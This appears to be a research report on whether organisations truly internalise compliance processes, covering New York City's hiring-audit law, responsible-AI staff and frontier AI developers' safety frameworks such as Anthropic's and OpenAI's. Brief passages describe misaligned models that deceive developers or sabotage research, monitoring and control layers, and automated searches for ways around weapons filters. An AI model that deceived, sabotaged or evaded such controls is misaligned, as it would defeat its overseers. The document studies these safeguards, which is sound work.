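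In anti-discrimination law, judges took decades to accept employers' own procedures as evidence of fair treatment, whereas the Texas legislature put a similar protection in the statute from the start. How the protection affects practice will probably depend on how closely courts look at a company's programme. If a court accepts a binder of policies, the protection gives the hotel chain a reason to write policies but not to use its risk assessments. The chain would have a reason to use them if the court asked for an example of a tool it had rejected or changed because of an assessment.

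### Customers and certificates

Customers also put pressure on companies, especially those that sell AI systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people who work on "responsible AI", companies' usual term for efforts to make AI fair, explainable, private and safe. In two recent studies, work on explaining a system's decisions gained support inside companies once customers asked for it. Leading firms have also begun to set responsible-AI criteria for the software they buy. The hotel chain might ask its supplier how often the software favours men over women, and refuse to sign a contract without an answer.

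A supplier that receives such questions from many customers may seek certification to ISO 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI systems. Like the quality standard ISO 9001, it requires an organisation to audit its own work. The organisation must also assess the risks of its AI systems, but the standard does not set a limit on the difference between men's and women's scores. LawFuel reports that a programme aligned with ISO 42001 would also have met the requirement Colorado has repealed.

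The outside audits for ISO 42001 have the same weaknesses as those for ISO 9001. The standard is also too new for anyone to have returned to certified companies a decade later, as researchers did in Spain for ISO 9001.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, specifies the process employers must follow. An employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test each tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Candidates may ask to be assessed another way, but the employer need not agree unless another law requires it.

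The auditor compares how groups fare by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these. For a tool that selects candidates, the main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose the hotel chain's software advances 90 of 300 men (30%) and 54 of 200 women (27%). The impact ratio for women is 27 ÷ 30, or 0.9. Under a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without violating that law. Illinois, by contrast, has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026, as well as requiring notice, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

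Employers in New York also have great discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the hotel chain tells recruiters to give the score and the applicant's experience equal weight, it can conclude that its software is outside the law, even though another chain using the same software would need an audit if it gave the score slightly more weight.

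### The search for audits at 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested what an ordinary applicant could find out. In the autumn of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers as if looking for a job, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers recorded 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

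An employer with no notice on its website may still be obeying the law, so these numbers do not show how many employers broke it. The employer might not use such a tool, or its tool might fall outside the definition. It might also email the notice after someone applies, which the students could not see because they submitted no applications. Other employers may never have heard of the law, or may have commissioned an audit and decided to hide it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider cannot tell whether a missing document is a violation.

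The researchers also asked employers directly, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, so the law had changed its conduct without producing an audit.

Null compliance makes it impossible to calculate what share of covered employers obey the law. If 20 of the 391 employers were using tools covered by the law, 18 audits would mean that 90% of them had published one. If 300 were, the figure would be 6%. A later count would not solve the problem, because a rise in published audits could mean that more employers were complying or simply that more were using the tools.

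The audits that employers publish may also be the favourable ones. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The employers may have withheld these audits because a poor result could help an applicant sue for discrimination, which may cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day for each violation. This is the reverse of ceremonial adoption, since these employers carried out the audit but kept it from outsiders.

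### What the published audits can show

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. An audit contains many ratios, and a single low one is enough to put it in this group, so the contrast with the earlier study is smaller than it seems.

The larger problem is missing information. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group. If x is the number of unknown applicants, the group's true selection rate must lie between two limits:

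selected ÷ (applicants + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applicants + x)

If another 100 people applied to the hotel chain without stating their sex, and all were women the software rejected, the selection rate for women would fall from 27% to 18% and the impact ratio from 0.9 to 0.6. Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the impact ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure was 28%.

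Some audits had little connection with the employer's own hiring. The law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so the hotel chain could publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Auditors may also use invented "test data" when there is too little real data, and did so in 16% of the audit reports. In at least one, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. This is a clear case of means-ends decoupling, because an employer could commission and publish an audit like this in good faith every year and never learn whether it was treating applicants fairly.

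Gerchick and colleagues also give some evidence on whether employers keep up the audits. The law requires a new audit each year that a tool is in use, but of the 25 audit reports they found from 2023, they could find a 2024 successor for only 13. At the time, they knew of no case in which the city had enforced the law. Employers may have stopped complying once they saw that nobody was checking, but some may have stopped using the tool or moved the report, and others may have published a new one after the search ended.

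### How the city enforced the law

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, and an applicant who does not know that software rejected them has little reason to complain. People who complained might not have reached the department. The city's hotline misrouted 75% of the test calls that state auditors made about hiring software, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

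The New York State Comptroller published the auditors' findings in December 2025. The city's department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The state's auditors reviewed the same documents and found at least 17 possible problems. They concluded that the department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, and they called its enforcement ineffective.

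The department thus did not follow its own formal procedure for checking employers' formal procedures. The low number of violations it found is no evidence that employers were complying. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. A demonstration would let officials see how much weight recruiters give to a score, which they cannot learn from a website.

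### Responsible-AI staff and the launch date

To learn what happens inside a company when someone discovers that a tool may be unfair, researchers have mostly interviewed the staff responsible, since studies of hiring audits cannot show this. In the early studies, published between 2019 and 2022, companies often had no such staff, and developers found bias by accident or after a public scandal. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies*, interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners and found that many companies had published principles but relatively few had made lasting changes to put them into practice.

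Deng and colleagues found clear changes in studies from 2023 onwards. Companies had created specialist posts, and many had regular procedures for testing fairness and recording how a system performed. At some, managers had begun to judge employees partly on keeping these records. Staff often won support for this work by pointing to laws that were already in force or on the way, so outside pressure affected how companies spent money.

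The new staff still had little power over the product. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work lower priority than other AI development. Teams were understaffed, and some jobs were insecure. A few companies had boards to review AI systems, but these often lacked clear authority or had little connection to development.

Product teams usually set the schedule and budget, and specialists had to fit their tests into the time that remained. Suppose a specialist at the hotel chain's supplier discovers, two weeks before a new version is due, that it gives lower scores to applicants with foreign qualifications. A proper investigation would take a month. In many of the studies, senior managers resisted responsible-AI work that would cost money or delay a launch. In two studies, from 2024 and 2025, staff said they had time only for superficial bias checks.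 Companies where this happens fail the test of keeping a process when it costs money or causes delay.

*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) reports on research inside a technology organisation that wanted all its teams to adopt responsible-AI processes. The researchers joined the organisation planning to improve its templates, checklists and audits. After sitting in on governance and project meetings in 2023, they decided that the more pressing problem was that many practitioners resisted the process or saw no connection between it and their work.

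Some staff who use fairness tools misunderstand them. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues describe, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without knowing what each one meant, then picked some to justify their system. These measures can conflict, so a team that runs enough of them will often find one that makes its system look fair.

The interviews have their own bias, since specialists in any field may say they need more staff and influence. But so many studies report the same resistance near a launch that exaggeration is unlikely to explain all of it. A more serious limitation is that the research concentrates on people who build AI systems, often at technology companies, and mostly on systems that preceded today's generative AI. A hotel chain that buys its software may have nobody in a similar role.

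### Whether these processes last or prevent harm

The study in Deng and colleagues' review that comes closest to a long-term comparison is by Emmanuelle Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to take AI ethics more seriously over that period. This is evidence that individuals' attitudes changed, but it does not show whether their employers kept any particular process going.

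Evidence about harm is even weaker. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. The review describes what staff know, which tools they use and what gets in their way, but does not estimate whether companies with more of these processes treat fewer people unfairly. Deng and colleagues call for researchers to follow teams over long periods and to test how well the processes work in practice.

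The new specialist posts are the best reason for optimism. At the funding agency that Tilcsik studied, people hired to maintain a system that existed only on paper eventually put it into practice. Responsible-AI staff could do the same if they are promoted to posts with power over products, but the interviews suggest that few have that power so far.

Inventories of AI systems are also useful, because a company cannot test a tool that its managers do not know about. But an inventory is reliable only if the reports behind it are accurate and complete. New York City documented a record number of algorithmic tools in its agencies in March 2026, yet a state audit that year criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools (City & State New York, 2026). A longer list may mean that agencies are reporting more carefully or that they are using more AI.

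Buyers' questions could have more effect than either, because a supplier that ignores them may lose the sale. The effect depends on which answers the buyer accepts. If the hotel chain accepts a certificate, or an audit based on other companies' applicants, the supplier has no need to examine how the software works there. For its questions to have more effect, the chain would have to test the software on its own applicants and be willing to reject it.

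Colorado may soon provide better evidence. The state's new law will not require companies to continue the risk-management programmes they started in preparation for the 2024 act. The state attorney general has also said enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust to the new rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this promise is not binding. Even so, a company that expects lenient enforcement has less reason to keep a process only for show.

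Researchers would need to find out now which companies have such programmes and whether any has ever changed or stopped a project because of one. They would also have to allow for pressure from outside Colorado, because California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day as Colorado's new law (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Companies that operate only in Colorado would therefore be the clearest test.

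## The written safety frameworks of frontier AI developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. In most of the industries described so far, a law or a customer required a process first, and the organisation then decided how seriously to take it. A safety framework is a published document on how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The first appeared in 2023 as one company's voluntary policy. By January 2026, California law required the largest developers to publish a framework, and European law required them to manage similar risks.

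Developers that adopted frameworks voluntarily did not necessarily value the process for its own sake. Governments were already considering laws, and a company with a framework could hope to influence those laws and to reassure customers and recruits. But because the voluntary frameworks came first, researchers can compare what developers promised before a regulator could enforce it with what they promised afterwards.

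### From one company's policy to a common format

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to introducing stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. For example, if tests suggested that a new model could help a biology graduate make a dangerous pathogen, Anthropic would need filters to block such requests and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail and left level 4 and above largely undefined.

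Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had hoped people across the fast-growing company would treat building certain safeguards as urgent if a launch depended on them. It also hoped that competitors might copy the policy and that legislators might draw on it. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published a framework in May 2024.

That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks by early 2026,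 so at least eight of the 20 signatories had not published one as promised.

The frameworks look alike but commit companies to different things. Meta's framework of February 2025 commits the company to stop developing a model if it poses a "critical" risk that Meta cannot reduce. OpenAI's version of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In August 2025 xAI set numerical conditions for release, including that a model must lie in fewer than half the cases on MASK, an honesty test. An outsider could easily check that condition, but a model could meet it and still lie in nearly half the cases.

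### What the laws require

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law concerns catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

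A large developer must write a framework, publish it and follow it. The framework has to describe how the company decides that a model may be dangerous, how it reduces the risk, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It also has to cover models that the company uses only internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

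A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new frontier model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use of its models, normally every three months. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the office, and 24 hours to alert the authorities if people are in imminent danger. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report dangers. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, for breaches of these reporting and framework rules.

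New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. A developer that signs its safety chapter must write a framework and send the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model. It must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people. It agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, by criteria it sets itself. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only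 the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign but still has to comply with the Act.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Start date** | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
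| **Who enforces it** | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission |
| **Highest penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law does not set a level of safety but holds developers to their own promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. If a developer promised to test every model for a month to see whether it could help someone make a pathogen, then skipped the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general could seek a penalty. A competitor that promised only an afternoon of testing, and did it, would have kept its word.

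The maximum penalty for one violation in California is also small for companies of this size. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors, 30,000 times that amount. A public finding that a company had misled people about catastrophic risk would probably hurt it more than the fine.

Legislators largely adopted a format that the companies had designed, much as judges had accepted employers' own procedures. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and, just before it took effect, wrote that the law would ensure that developers' existing commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later" as models became more capable or competition grew.

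### A legal document and a voluntary one

In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its duties under SB 53 and other laws, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. OpenAI did much the same in May 2026, when it published a Frontier Governance Framework covering its duties in California and the EU. OpenAI (2026) describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach. The table compares the risks each document covers, using the February 2026 version of Anthropic's voluntary policy and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's.

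| | Legal document | Voluntary document |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI and loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI; automated research |
| **OpenAI** | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Biological and chemical threats; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |

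One way to understand the split, and the way both companies describe it, is that the legal document sets a minimum and leaves the company free to do more. Anthropic wants its voluntary policy to express what it considers best practice, even where the law requires less or something different. OpenAI points out that its Preparedness Framework applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model. This could matter a great deal, because a developer that finds a more efficient way to train a dangerous model may stay below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

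The minimum is, however, broader than the voluntary policies in one respect, since both legal documents list kinds of risk that the voluntary ones leave out. OpenAI's legal document has the same four headings as the European Code. For weapons, it sorts models into three tiers. A model reaches the second tier when it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and the third when it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. The document sets no tiers for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and expects to deal with it mainly by monitoring models after release. The company seems to have added the heading because of the law, before it had a method for handling the risk. Staff may now develop one, as they did at Tilcsik's agency, or the heading may remain a placeholder.

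The less favourable interpretation is that the split separates commitments a regulator can enforce from those the company only hopes to meet. Breaking a promise in the legal document can lead to a penalty, so the company has a reason to keep that document vague. Promises in the voluntary document still impress employees, customers and journalists, and the company can withdraw them when they become inconvenient. If so, the split is a form of decoupling, because the binding policy never has to match the ambitious one.

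The documents fit both interpretations. OpenAI made at least one substantial promise in its legal framework, not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, although the company decides what is acceptable through "holistic judgment". The voluntary policies are also not completely separate from the law, because SB 53 forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. The attorney general could arguably act against a company that misrepresented how it follows its voluntary policy, though no court has settled this. Better evidence comes from what a company does with its voluntary promises after separating them from its legal ones. Anthropic rewrote its voluntary promises within two months of the split.

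### The rewriting of Anthropic's policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready, but the policy allowed exceptions. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote in the second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to cases where any competitor was about to pass one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

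Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, drops the commitment. It instead separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For a model that could help someone with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the two are similar, and Anthropic promises to keep its level 3 safeguards or better.

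For more powerful models, Anthropic's own commitments diverge from its recommendations for all developers. One threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even teams backed by powerful states could not use or steal it to cause a catastrophe. For itself, the company promises to run ambitious security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the findings. It could do all of this and still release a model without being able to make the argument these measures are meant to support.

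Anthropic still promises to delay a model of this kind if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can show that catastrophic risk is under control. In that case, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies if even one careless competitor is close behind. Anthropic considers that situation likely, and it is also when the pressure to release would be greatest.

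The new version adds regular risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report that estimates the overall danger from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it believes the benefits justify the risk. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. The roadmap lists goals with target dates. Anthropic publicly grades its own progress towards them but does not treat them as hard commitments.

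### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that one company cannot control the total risk. If it paused while others continued, it says, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

Anthropic also found its thresholds much harder to apply than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing them does not prove that a model could help someone make a weapon in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

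The company had the same difficulty with automated research. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote its policy, it announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold at which the policy required a detailed case that the company had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. It added that ruling out that a model had reached the threshold was becoming difficult and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. The rewritten policy, version 3.0, removed both the threshold and the requirement.

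Finally, some safeguards may be impossible for a company to build alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which concluded that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic had hoped governments would be ready to help by the time it needed them, but it found that they had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness.

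Anthropic thought some of the old policy had worked. To meet the level 3 standard, the company developed better filters for dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, and it activated the safeguards in May 2025 at a cost it considered reasonable. This is evidence that the policy changed the company's work, although it comes from the company. Anthropic had also just made the standard slightly easier to meet. A revision that took effect on 14 May 2025, which Anthropic called minor, narrowed the group of insiders against whom the security measures had to protect the model weights.

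Anthropic removed its old promise to pause before the situation it feared had arisen, so the promise was never really tested. The company kept the safeguards it could maintain and withdrew in advance from those it might not be able to, which counts against internalisation. But Anthropic believes that pausing while others continued would make the world less safe. If that is right, abandoning the promise is consistent with valuing safety, and outsiders cannot easily distinguish this reason from a commercial one that leads to the same decision.

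### GovAI's criticisms and partial defence

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but became more positive as they studied it. They still think that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause attracts public scrutiny and perhaps regulators, while publishing a report that admits high risk and releasing the model anyway will cause much less alarm. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments.

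They also object that competitors that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may now weaken them without adding anything in return. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has, and that the company could have promised more itself, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys its most capable models. Their last objection is that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. Version 3.0 requires an outside review only if a report covers a model above the very high research threshold and Anthropic considers the published version significantly redacted.

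Williams and Freund defend the new version by comparing three options they think Anthropic had. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have encouraged the company to argue that its model added little risk even when this was untrue. Williams and Freund prefer the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment Anthropic would not follow. They also value the risk reports, since no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way, and they note that Anthropic lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

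Meyer and Rowan's theory would have predicted the second course, because admitting the problem costs an organisation legitimacy. Anthropic did lose some legitimacy, as Williams and Freund report that people complained the company had let them believe the commitment was binding. Anthropic closed a possible gap between policy and practice by changing the policy. An outsider who wanted the old promise kept may see little difference between this and decoupling, but employees and regulators now have a more accurate idea of what the company will do.

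### Revisions since February

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.1 made clear that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). This does not commit Anthropic to pausing, and any company has that freedom without a policy. Version 3.2 partly answered the complaint about self-grading by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a risk report and requiring the trust's approval for Anthropic's choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, and version 3.4 took effect on 8 July.

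The roadmap has led to some completed work. By April, Anthropic had launched its planned security research projects and finished an internal report on how keeping data for longer could improve its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat everything that the hundreds of participants in Anthropic's public reward programme could find. This work was technically difficult, but none of it required Anthropic to delay a model, so it does not show what the company would do if safety conflicted with a launch date.

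### Federal proposals and a voluntary accord

The federal government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. In a June 2026 executive order, it requested a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A developer should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor or evaluator check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all three. The accord extends these ideas to companies with weaker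 frameworks. An auditor who examines whether controls work could also learn more than one who reads a policy.

But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, relied on the same kind of promise and, unlike INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, had no regulator backing it. Basu reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

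Members of Congress have proposed binding rules that would also limit state regulation of AI. A draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under a single national standard (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Anthropic drafted its own variation, which leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged Anthropic's draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

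In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a federal law should also limit how fast AI can improve itself. He opposed a general pause but wrote that if Anthropic came to believe it could not build AI safely, "we would stop". This is close to the promise Anthropic had removed from its policy nine months earlier, and only Anthropic can judge whether the condition is met.

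If Congress overrode SB 53 without imposing an equivalent duty, researchers could see which practices developers kept. Most developers would probably keep publishing frameworks, since they did so before the law, so researchers would learn little from this about the law's effect. They would learn more from whether developers kept practices they had adopted only because of a law, such as the regular summaries of risks from internal use that California requires.

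### What scores for frameworks measure

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered identifying, analysing and reducing risks, and governing the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and the highest went to Anthropic's framework, in a version that preceded the rewriting. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

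Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on the risk the company would accept, such as a maximum yearly chance of a disaster. They also did not specify which model abilities would make the company pause development, and they had no systematic way to look for risks nobody had yet thought of.

The AI Safety Index grades AI developers in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The others include how companies assess risks, what harm their current models do and how they govern themselves. The index is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators from public sources and a survey of the companies, and outside experts graded eight developers. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. The other five, including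 Meta and xAI, received a D or D−. No company scored above a D for its plans to control AI far more capable than people.

The two assessments broadly agree on which companies are ahead, but they use some of the same documents, so neither independently confirms the other. A company that tells the public little will score badly on both, even if its engineers are careful.

Scoring a document also gives the company credit for promises that nobody expects it to keep. Williams and Freund were less worried than others about Anthropic dropping its pause commitment, partly because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause. A scorer who looked for a pause commitment would have rated the old policy above the new one, even if Anthropic would have behaved identically under both. Better writing alone could also raise a company's score. Counting signed permits at a chemical plant has the same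 flaw, since a signature doesn't show that anyone followed the procedure.

Anthropic's own records show what a scorer would miss. In 2024 the company reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one set of tests three days late. Some tests had also left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, so they might have underestimated the danger, although Anthropic thought this unlikely. The review is modest evidence that the policy was really used, because people compared their work with it and published the differences. But the company dealt with the late tests partly by extending the interval between them from three months to six, which may have produced better tests, as Anthropic argued, or just made the rule easier to follow.

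The risk reports contain more about practice than a framework does. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes in detail how the company monitors its models' work inside the company, and includes a section in which Claude reviews the risk assessment, but it is still the company's own account. The policy also provides for an outside review about once a year. That review covers only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, so the company could pass it even if its models were too dangerous to release.

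An outsider would need to see decisions as people make them to learn whether a framework governs the work. That includes seeing which tests a team cut short before a launch, who objected, and whether a manager ever held a model back because of a test result. Amodei has called for evaluators with nearly the same access as employees, and Anthropic has begun to work with some. These evaluators could also check whether the engineers who run the tests have read the framework.

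## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 under commercial pressure

Outsiders rarely see how a frontier developer chooses between its safety rules and its launch dates. In 2026, a disputed release, a cyberattack by AI agents, a cancelled model and two resignations revealed some of these choices at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to move quickly. OpenAI was trying to regain the lead in AI coding tools and raise money, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

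The four tests of internalisation apply to both companies: whether staff follow a safety process in daily work, when nobody inspects, when doing so means giving something up, and after outside pressure ends. Outsiders know much more about OpenAI, partly because California investigated and sued it. That there is less information about Anthropic is not evidence that its staff behaved better.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

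In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary safety policy. A model at this level might, for example, carry out a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target without human help.

Within days a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore SB 53, the California law that requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without the required safeguards against misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions, for instance by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

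The argument was about a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that lists the risks at each level of ability beside the safeguards it requires. At the high level for cybersecurity, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", meaning extensive use inside OpenAI, and adds no further condition. But the risk column describes this danger as arising "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

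In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had only recently noticed the problem. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model with both abilities, and it judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

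OpenAI's reading is plausible. The safeguard would have little purpose if the risk it addresses could not arise, and another table in the framework gives long-range autonomy as the reason to prepare a report on misalignment safeguards. But autonomy is not among the conditions in the safeguards column. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written before the dispute, took the table to mean that the high level "probably" triggered the safeguards. A careful reader could be unsure which interpretation was right. OpenAI chose the one that let it go ahead, and explained it only when it released the model.

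Even on that interpretation, OpenAI needed to know that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and it had no reliable test for this. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The results in the system card are mixed:

- The model completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI wrote that its performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".
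- US government testers found that it was still making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours.
- It failed every challenge in an outside company's test of planning and carrying out attacks in several stages.

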